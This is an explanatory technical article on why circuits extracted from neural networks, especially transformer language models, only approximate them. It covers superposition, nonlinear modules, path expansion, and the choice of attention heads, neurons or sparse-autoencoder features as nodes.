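# Why circuits extracted from neural networks are approximations

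## What a circuit is, and what it means to split a network into parts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In a typical layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A common function, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers choose the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the weights. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers try to work that out afterwards, much as a programmer might try to recover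 readable source code from a compiled program.

A circuit is a small subgraph of a network's computation, made up of a few parts and the connections between them, that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. The circuits that researchers extract from language models usually only approximate the network. This is partly because the network's building blocks may not divide into pieces that a person can understand, and partly because of the extraction methods.

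### The circuits programme

The programme takes its name and main ideas from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which draws on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The paper makes three claims, which it describes as speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network, and that each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer (sometimes just one neuron). The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper has only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, but extracting a circuit from one network does not depend on it. The method depends on the first two. If features are the nodes of a graph and the weights are its edges, a researcher can read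 the graph directly from the network without fitting anything to it.

Their best-known example is the curve detector. An early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, explains that curves were chosen because researchers disagreed about whether neurons track meaningful properties at all, and curve detectors are only a modest step beyond the edge detectors that nearly everyone accepts.

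These neurons get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A five-by-five grid of weights links an early detector to a later one, with a weight for each position where the early detector might fire. When the two respond most strongly to similar orientations, the positive weights lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights, so the later neuron fires when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. When the early detector responds most strongly to the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the later neuron.

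Such an interpretation can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further and built a small network by hand from the rules they had recovered. Its neurons respond to synthetic curves much as the learned ones do, over a range of radii and orientations.

Even this favourable case contains approximations. The grids of weights that Olah and colleagues display are often the product of two successive layers' weights, which ignores a ReLU between them. They also left a long tail of smaller weights, whose role they did not understand, out of their explanation because the large weights seemed to account for most of the circuit's behaviour.

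### The parts of a transformer

Most later work is on language models, nearly all of which are transformers, an architecture quite unlike InceptionV1. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of transformers that circuit researchers still use.

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, the embedding, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector starts off the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer takes the residual stream as its input and adds its own output back in, so that after the last layer

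final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs.

The equation is exact on every input, but it divides only the result into separate terms, not the computation that produces them. The output of the twentieth layer, for example, depends on everything the previous nineteen layers added.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs separately. Each head computes how much weight to give to each earlier token and copies some of the information found there to the current position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". A head that matches the second "Aunt" to the first can copy the word that followed the first "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally".

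Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. They compute many weighted sums of the residual stream's entries, apply a nonlinear function to each sum, and add up the results. The units that compute these sums are called neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. An account of a standard transformer that omits the MLP layers leaves out about two thirds of its parameters.

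Before each layer processes the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector according to its size. Descriptions of circuits often omit this step, and Elhage and colleagues ignored it in their framework for simplicity. For a single input, it is much like multiplying by a constant. But the constant varies between inputs and depends on the whole vector, so each contribution to the stream slightly changes the scaling of all the others.

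The model multiplies the final vector by a last matrix, called the unembedding. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A token with a higher logit gets a higher probability of coming next.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes two levels at which researchers look for circuits in this architecture. Some look for a minimal set of heads and MLP layers that reproduces an ability across a dataset of prompts. Others trace how individual features lead to the model's decision on a single prompt. Both results are called circuits, but a circuit of the second kind may not apply to other prompts.

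### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers who treated neurons as nodes found early on that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was responding to some subtle property shared by all three and concluded that it was not. They called such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

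They also found a clue to where such neurons come from. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network uses one fewer neuron. Representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference between the features.

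Suppose, for example, that each of a layer's activations consists of only two numbers, so that we can draw it as an arrow in a plane, and that the network has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart. To measure a feature, we project the arrow onto that feature's direction. The projections are as follows.

| Features present (strength 1 each) | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
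|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the readings for B and C are interference, and a ReLU removes them because they are negative. When A and B are both present, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the layer looks the same as when no feature is present. So the scheme works well if the features rarely occur together and badly otherwise. Each of the layer's two numbers also mixes several features. If A points along the horizontal axis, the horizontal number changes with A, B and C, and the vertical number changes with B and C.

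Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training produces such arrangements even when nobody designs them in. They trained small ReLU networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *n* dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*, so high-dimensional spaces have far more room than a plane.

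It is less certain how far this applies to large models. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for all their features. There is much better evidence that neurons in language models are mostly polysemantic than there is for any one explanation of why.

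*Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that, if the hypothesis holds, a real network may behave like a noisy simulation of a much larger one, in which every feature has its own neuron and features don't interfere with each other. A readable circuit would be a piece of that imagined larger network. The real network also contains interference, which a description in terms of clean features will miss, so the circuit will be inexact even when it has every feature right.

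### The claim, and three things it could mean

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) write in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* that the reduction of a network to circuits is "often rooted in post-hoc approximations" because of the "inherent non-decomposability of many modules in neural networks". A module here is a building block of the architecture, such as an attention layer, an MLP layer or a normalisation step. A post-hoc approximation is a simpler object, fitted or derived after training, that imitates the network with some error.

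The sentence comes from the introduction to a short workshop paper, where it motivates an architecture designed to be easier to take apart. The paper supports it only by citing a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, which used a fitted model to break activations into features. The paper doesn't list the modules it refers to or define non-decomposability, apart from remarking that the composition of non-linearities remains poorly understood. Non-decomposability can mean at least three things.

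The output of a ReLU neuron with two sources can't be split into contributions that each depend on one source alone and add up to the right output on every input. For example, a neuron that receives 3 from one source and −2 from another outputs 1, but passing the two inputs through separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Any account that assigns such contributions is therefore an approximation or holds for only one input.

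**An exact split exists, but it has too many parts for a person to read.** Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with only attention layers, setting normalisation aside, equals a sum of paths from input to output, each through some sequence of heads. The number of paths through two heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number through three heads grows with the cube. A model with twelve layers of twelve heads has 144 paths through one head, 9,504 through two, and about 23 trillion in total. A person has to leave out nearly all of them. The loss may be small, since Elhage and colleagues found that two-head paths contributed rather little to a two-layer model's predictions, though they thought such paths might matter much more in larger models.

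**An MLP layer can be split exactly into neurons, but most neurons have no single meaning.** The layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, and a few thousand neurons is a manageable number. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes similar problems with attention heads and whole layers. Attention heads are also polysemantic, and some representations seem to spread over several layers, so a single layer is the wrong unit too.

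Whether an MLP layer can be split exactly depends on the choice of parts. It splits exactly into neurons, but most of them are unreadable. Contributions from the layer's input features would be more useful to someone studying a circuit, but the layer doesn't split exactly into these because it is nonlinear. That limit can fairly be called inherent. The word fits less well when the list of parts is too long, because the limit is then how much someone is willing to read. It is also doubtful that unreadable parts are an inherent problem, since a better choice of parts might exist.

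### Where the error comes in

Whatever its cause, the approximation enters in stages. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a cycle of decomposing the network, describing what the parts do, and checking the description. For a circuit of features in a language model, this cycle usually becomes a longer sequence. A researcher chooses the nodes, substitutes simpler components for modules that do not split, builds a graph of the effects between nodes, prunes the graph until a person can read it, and tests the result by intervening on the original network.

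Each of these steps can add error. The chosen nodes may not be the units in which the network computes. A substitute reproduces only part of a module's output. The graph often covers a single prompt, with the attention weights frozen at their values on that prompt, so it gives little information about how the network would respond if those weights changed. Pruning removes many small effects, which can add up to a large one. The test can mislead if an intervention puts the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce.

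## Find which modules can be split exactly

Anyone who extracts a circuit should first work out which modules need no approximation. Every module of a transformer receives a sum of contributions from earlier layers, so the same test applies to all of them. A module with input a + b can be split exactly if its output equals a function of a alone plus a function of b alone, for every a and b. Matrix multiplication passes this test because W(a + b) = Wa + Wb. A module that thresholds the whole sum, or divides by its size, can't be split exactly.

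### The residual stream

The residual stream passes, since each layer only adds to it. When a later layer reads the stream, it starts by multiplying it by a matrix, and (normalisation aside) this multiplication acts on each term of the sum separately. If an early MLP layer writes its neurons' activations to the stream through a matrix W_out, and a later layer reads the stream through W_in, the early layer's direct contribution to the later layer's weighted sums is

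W_in W_out × (the early layer's activations).

Elhage and colleagues call the product W_in W_out the virtual weights between the two layers. This product gives the strength of the direct connection, however many layers lie between them, and a researcher can compute it from the weights without running the model.

The stream is split by source. Splitting it by individual entries would also be exact, but would explain very little. Rotating the stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, wouldn't change the model's behaviour, so the architecture doesn't give any individual entry a particular meaning.

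Crowding and cancellation make even the split by source harder to use than it looks. In the middle of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's entries by about 100 to one, and just as many neurons in later layers read from the same entries. Most pairs of neurons will therefore have some virtual weight between them, whether or not the connection does anything useful. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase information by writing the negative of what they read. If one layer adds 5 in some direction and a later one subtracts 5, the sum correctly lists both terms, but someone who looked only at the first would think the information reached the output.

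### Attention heads

Let x_j be the residual stream at position j, and let A_ij be the weight that an attention head gives to position j when it computes its output at position i. The weights for each i are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j.

The matrix W_V compresses the stream into a short vector, often with 64 or 128 entries, and W_O expands the result back to full size. Elhage and colleagues call this the output-value, or OV, part of the head. For given weights A it is linear, so the output splits exactly by position, and within each position by the layer that wrote each piece of x_j.

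The weights themselves depend on the input. The head first computes a score for each pair of positions:

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j).

This is the query-key, or QK, part. The vector W_Q x_i is the query, W_K x_j is the key, and the dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The score is a quadratic form, meaning that each of its terms is a product of two quantities from the stream. If the stream is a + b at position i and c + d at position j, the score is exactly the sum of four terms, one each for a with c, a with d, b with c, and b with d. So the score splits over pairs of sources but not over single sources, because how much a contributes depends on what is at position j.

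The head then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik).

The sum in the denominator runs over all the positions that the head can attend to, so every weight depends on every score. If there are three such positions and each has a score of 0, each gets a weight of one third. If the third score rises to 2, the weights become about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The head now moves only about a third as much information from the first position as before, although neither the first token nor its score has changed.

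Softmax also saturates. If one of two positions leads by 10 in score, it gets a weight of 0.99995, and a slightly larger or smaller lead barely changes that weight. A method that estimates importance from the effect of small changes will therefore assign almost no importance to whatever produced the lead, even though the head would attend elsewhere without it. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient-based attribution could miss an essential part of a circuit for this reason.

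Researchers commonly get around softmax by freezing the attention weights at their values for one prompt. The exact algebra is also useful without that step. In a model with a single attention layer, multiplying the OV and QK matrices by the embedding and unembedding gives two tables for each head. One lists the attention score for every pair of tokens, and the other lists how each attended token changes the logit of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The logit changes depend only on the attended token, "keep", so the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They called these errors bugs and found such cases very common in the tables. A researcher can predict them from the weights alone.

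### Normalisation

The usual normalisation step in a language model is LayerNorm. It replaces the stream x at one position with

LN(x) = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β.

Here μ is the mean of the entries of x, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned vectors that stay the same for every input. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are both linear, so a researcher can merge these steps, and the constant β, into the next layer's matrices without changing the model's output. Only the division by σ remains, and σ depends on the whole vector.

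For an example with two entries, suppose that the normalisation step just divides the vector by its length. (RMSNorm, a common variant that doesn't subtract the mean, does this up to a constant factor.) One layer has written (3, 0) and another (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8). If we keep the divisor at 5, the first layer's share is (0.6, 0) and the second's is (0, 0.8), which add up to the normalised vector. But if we delete the first layer's contribution, the stream becomes (0, 4), which normalises to (0, 1). The original output minus this one is (0.6, −0.2), so the first layer was also reducing the second entry, even though it wrote nothing there.

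Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from treating LayerNorm's divisor, σ, as constant in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model. For each attention head, they computed how much the correct token's logit changed when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream. They then estimated the same effect with σ held constant, a common method called direct logit attribution. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). The gap was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work with a constant in place of σ.

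The 49% needs careful reading because, with the divisor held constant, the shares of the heads and other components still add up to the right logit, as they did in the example. The estimate goes wrong when someone uses a head's share to predict the effect of deleting that head. The true effects of deletion in the example are (0.6, −0.2) and (−0.4, 0.8), which add up to (0.2, 0.6) instead of the correct total, (0.6, 0.8). No single set of numbers can both add up to the correct total and predict the effects of deletion while the divisor depends on the whole vector.

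The same problem occurs at every layer, because each layer normalises the stream before reading it. Baroni and colleagues point out that each component affects almost every later component through σ. But normalisation probably isn't the main obstacle. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how replacing an activation would change the output. Removing LayerNorm did not make the method significantly more accurate, so most of its error presumably comes from the other nonlinear modules.

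### MLP layers

If neuron i has the activation a_i, and v_i is the vector that it writes to the stream, an MLP layer's exact split into neurons is

output = Σ_i a_i v_i, where a_i = f(w_i · x + b_i).

The vector w_i holds the neuron's input weights, b_i is a constant called the bias, and f is the nonlinear function. The weighted sum inside the brackets also splits exactly over the features or earlier layers that make up x. The neuron's output generally doesn't, because f acts on the total.

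Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is 1 if some feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The neuron outputs 1 for (1, 1) and 0 otherwise, so it detects that both features are present. Its output cannot be written as g(x₁) + h(x₂) for any functions g and h. If it could, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would have the same sum as the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), since both pairs use each value of each input once. But the first pair adds up to 1 and the second to 0.

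One can still divide the output of 1 between the two inputs, but only by choosing a rule.

| Rule for the input (1, 1) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each input produces alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What disappears when we remove each input | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| What each adds, with x₁ first | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What each adds, with x₂ first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The average over both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

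All of these are correct answers to slightly different questions. Averaging over both orders treats the inputs equally and leaves no remainder, but a reader who sees 0.5 and 0.5 can't tell this neuron from one that computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which responds to either feature by itself.

An exact description needs a term for the combination. On these four inputs the neuron equals x₁x₂, so we could credit the whole output to the pair. This works for two inputs, but a neuron may receive many features at once, and its output can depend on any subset of them. With 100 features that are each present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, and an exact expansion may need a term for every one. (A bilinear layer needs terms only for pairs.)

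Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, uses the word "non-decomposable" for this difficulty. He writes a ReLU layer as the product of the weighted sums and a list of ones and zeros that indicates which neurons are on. The list determines which output features the layer builds, so an explanation of the layer has to explain the list. He objects that the only general way to get the list is to run the layer and compare each neuron's activation with its weighted sum, which assumes the computation that needs explaining. This slightly overstates the problem for a ReLU, because whether a neuron is on depends only on the sign of its weighted sum, and that sum splits exactly over the features. But his conclusion still holds, because the sign depends on all the terms together.

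It is also probably what Dooms and colleagues meant by non-decomposable modules. The earlier *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) observes that interpretability researchers had treated MLP layers as undecomposable, and attributes this to nonlinear functions that act on each neuron separately. Many recent models have a gated version of the layer. Its output is still an exact sum over neurons, but each neuron multiplies one weighted sum of its inputs by a nonlinear function of a second weighted sum.

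### Linear pieces

A ReLU layer does have another exact description, because nothing nonlinear is left once we know which neurons are on. Neurons that are off output 0, and the others output their weighted sums unchanged. The neuron above, for instance, equals x₁ + x₂ − 1 where that sum is positive and 0 elsewhere.

This also works for a stack of such layers. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) shows how to compute the formula. For a given input, the method records the state of every neuron, replaces each activation function with the straight line that applies in that state, and multiplies out the weight matrices. For a classifier, the result is a single linear function of the input, followed by the usual conversion into probabilities. It matches the network exactly for every input that puts the neurons in the same states.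 These inputs form a polytope, a region with flat sides.

An exact linear account of a ReLU network is easy to get for one input, but it holds only for a limited range of inputs. At (1, 1), our neuron's formula gives each input a credit of 1 and the threshold a credit of −1. When both features are absent, the same formula gives −1, but the neuron outputs 0.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, found the same effect in an image classifier. They scaled up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, all by the same factor. This didn't change the direction of the activations, so a linear network would have predicted the same class. In the real network, some later neurons switched on or off, and the prediction became "cheetah".

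To describe the network on all inputs, we would need the formula for every polytope. With n ReLU neurons there are at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, but many of these can't occur. For example, ten neurons with two inputs correspond to ten lines in a plane, which divide it into at most 56 regions, far fewer than 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This reduction helps much less at the size of a language model. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the maximum number of regions for a single layer as the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, j) for j from 0 to the number of inputs. With 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the sizes in GPT-2 Small, this maximum is more than 10⁷⁰⁰.

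These are maximums, and typical networks have fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the average number of activation patterns in a randomly initialised network is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, however deep the network is. In their experiments, the bound also held during training. The bound is manageable for a network with two or three inputs, but an MLP layer in a language model has hundreds or thousands, so it allows far more patterns than anyone could list.

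A list of only the patterns that occur in some collection of text would be nearly as long as the text, because with thousands of neurons, two tokens would seldom share a pattern exactly. Black and colleagues hoped to group polytopes instead, since neighbouring ones differ in only a few neurons and should have similar formulas. Grouping would shorten the list, but a single formula for a whole group is again an approximation. They also acknowledge that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions.

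Many language models, including GPT-2, don't have these pieces, because their neurons use a smooth function called GELU instead of a ReLU. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. It looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, but it is slightly curved throughout.

| Weighted sum | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
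| 2 | 2 | 1.95 |

The function is curved over every range of inputs, however narrow, so no linear formula is exact in any region of the layer's inputs. Black and colleagues suggest that "soft" polytopes with blurred boundaries might work for such functions. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), other researchers have built a piecewise linear approximation of the network and counted the approximation's regions. Both methods introduce approximation before anyone tries to shorten the description.

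### Paths through the attention layers

It would be natural to conclude that nonlinear functions cause all the trouble. A transformer without MLP layers or normalisation, and with given attention weights, is a good test of this, because it is entirely linear. Each layer outputs its input plus the outputs of its heads. If we write 1 for leaving the stream as it is and h₁ to h₁₂ for the heads, a layer of twelve heads multiplies the stream by (1 + h₁ + … + h₁₂). Two layers multiply it by

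(1 + k₁ + … + k₁₂)(1 + h₁ + … + h₁₂),

where the k's are the heads of the second layer. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the brackets, which they call path expansion. The result has 13² = 169 terms. One is the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding, 24 paths go through one head, and 144 go through a head in each layer.

Every term is a linear function from the input tokens to the logits, and the terms add up exactly to the model's output. A path through two heads acts like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two original patterns. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the combined path moves information from two tokens back.

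For twelve such layers, the same multiplication gives 13¹² terms, which are the 23 trillion paths mentioned earlier. Reading one path per second would take roughly 740,000 years. The list is exact, so a better method of fitting would not shorten it.

The total may make the situation look worse than it is, because most of the paths are long. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) derives the same expansion and counts the paths by length. With L layers of H heads, C(L, l) × Hˡ paths pass through exactly l heads. In the twelve-layer model, about 94% of the paths pass through ten or more heads.

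Dong and colleagues also give a reason to expect long paths to matter less. They proved that, under a condition on the size of the weights, each attention layer a path passes through makes the vectors at different positions more alike, and the remaining differences shrink extremely fast as the number of layers grows. A long path therefore tends to give every position nearly the same vector, which is of little use for predicting different next tokens. They infer that an attention-only network with a residual stream behaves like a collection of shallow networks. However, the proof covers only attention, and MLP layers slow the effect, so it doesn't justify dropping the long paths from a full transformer without checking.

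Elhage and colleagues found a way to do this kind of check without listing the paths. They run the model once and record its attention weights. In a second run, they impose those weights and save each head's output instead of adding it to the stream, which leaves only the direct path. In the third run, they add the saved outputs to the stream in place of the new ones, which brings in all the paths through one head. Each further run allows paths one head longer, and the improvement in the model's predictions from one run to the next measures the combined contribution of all paths of the added length. Using this method, they found that two-head paths contributed little in their two-layer model.

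That measurement takes the attention weights as given. The scores that determine those weights can also be expanded into sums, and these grow faster because each score multiplies two streams. After one layer of twelve heads, the stream is a sum of 13 terms, so every score in the second layer is a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms. The circuit that continues "Aunt" with "Sally" depends on a term of this kind. A first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so the key at "Sally" carries information about "Aunt", which matches the query at the second "Aunt". By the twelfth layer, the stream is a sum of 13¹¹ terms, and a single score is a sum of 13²², or about 3 × 10²⁴.

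Even a single term can be too big to read. The expanded OV table for one head in a one-layer model has a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens, so it has about 2.5 billion entries. Two thin matrices with 6.4 million numbers in total can store the same table, because the head passes everything through a vector of 64 entries, but a reader could not interpret those numbers. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of such a model to understanding a huge linear regression, where every step of the algorithm is clear but there is far too much of it to hold in mind.

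An exact description isn't necessarily short, so part of the approximation in a circuit comes from leaving out some of its many terms. We can compute this error on any input by subtracting the terms we kept from the total. We can't do the same for nonlinear modules, because there is no correct way to divide the output of a softmax or a GELU between its inputs.

In practice the two problems occur together, and solving the first doesn't remove the second. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made the direct effects between their features linear by replacing the MLP layers and freezing attention and normalisation, but the resulting graphs could still have millions of edges for a short prompt.

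## Choose the nodes: attention heads, neurons or learned features

A circuit is a graph, so researchers must decide what its nodes stand for before they extract it. The number of possible nodes depends on this choice. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 234 components (attention heads and whole MLP layers), 239,616 MLP neurons and, in one widely used set, 425,984 learned features. Heads and neurons are parts of the network, so using them as nodes adds no error. Learned features come from a second model that researchers fit to the network's activations, and it reproduces those activations only roughly. Researchers accept this error because they find most heads and neurons hard to describe.

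### Attention heads and whole layers

A graph of heads is small enough to explore by hand. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave the best-known example, a circuit in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

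Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people, let the change reach the logits only by direct paths, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. They then looked for the heads that influence the ones they had found, and so on towards the input.

The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Its main route has three steps:

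1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads pick up this signal and turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

If this account is right and the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. When they added an extra mention of John instead, it fell to 0.4%.

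To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences about unrelated people. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But the MLP layers ran as usual. The model could still do the task when they removed any one MLP layer after the first, but failed when they removed all of those later layers together. The 87% is therefore the performance of the 26 heads plus MLP layers that nobody had explained.

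They also ran a stricter test by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both should get worse by the same amount. Both did when the heads removed were random sets or whole classes, but a search for the worst cases found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly the size of the original logit difference. A better score also didn't mean a more complete circuit. A smaller circuit without two of the classes came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26 heads did.

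Attention heads and functions don't match one to one. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but only four had behaved much like name movers before the removal. One of the others seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

A single head can also do different jobs. The circuit includes induction heads, which can continue "Aunt" with "Sally" when "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", not to predict the word after it. Ameisen and colleagues reject whole components as nodes because each plays many unrelated roles across ordinary text. They also suspect that several heads may share the work of deciding where to attend. So a head is an exact node, but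 a label such as "name mover" may be right only for the sentences used to identify the head's role.

### Neurons

Neurons are much finer nodes and just as exact. Circuit researchers had mostly given up on them in language models because so many are polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this was premature, partly because earlier comparisons had mistakenly treated the entries of an MLP layer's summed output as its "neurons". Those entries have no special meaning, whereas the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

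Their main experiment tests subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Each example pairs two beginnings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and the measure m is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, here "are" and "is". They chose neurons on 300 pairs for each of four sentence patterns, and tested the circuit on 40 others by setting every unit outside it to its average activation. The score is

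faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m(nothing) is the value with every unit at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the same formula should give 0.

The result depended on how the neurons were ranked. With integrated gradients, a standard method that averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. A second method, RelP, needs only one gradient. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient of m, computed with the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function frozen. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and the gap to learned features closed. The ranking is approximate, but the test ran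 on the original model with its original neurons.

This is good evidence that neuron circuits can be as small and as faithful as circuits of learned features, at least for a simple grammatical behaviour. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also scored the connections, starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness.

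They also traced a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. So some neurons have a clear role, but they made the circuit readable by hand-picking less than a tenth of the neurons the method returned.

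### Learned features

The usual way to obtain learned features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the basic version. For an activation x, the encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc),

and the decoder computes

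x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The vector z has many more entries than x, but most of them are zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the network's activations, and the matching entry of z gives the strength of that feature. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constant vectors b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second keeps z sparse, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

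Because the loss has two parts, minimising it generally doesn't give a perfect reconstruction. Suppose an activation consists of one feature of strength 5 along a direction of length 1. The SAE minimises (5 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, z is 4.5, even though the SAE's direction is exactly right. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage by dropping the λz term and keeping only the k largest entries of z. But the reconstruction is then a combination of only k directions, and an activation with hundreds or thousands of entries will rarely equal such a combination exactly.

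A bigger dictionary reduces the error, but zero error is not a sensible goal in itself. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own entry. Such a dictionary would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, but it would not explain any of them.

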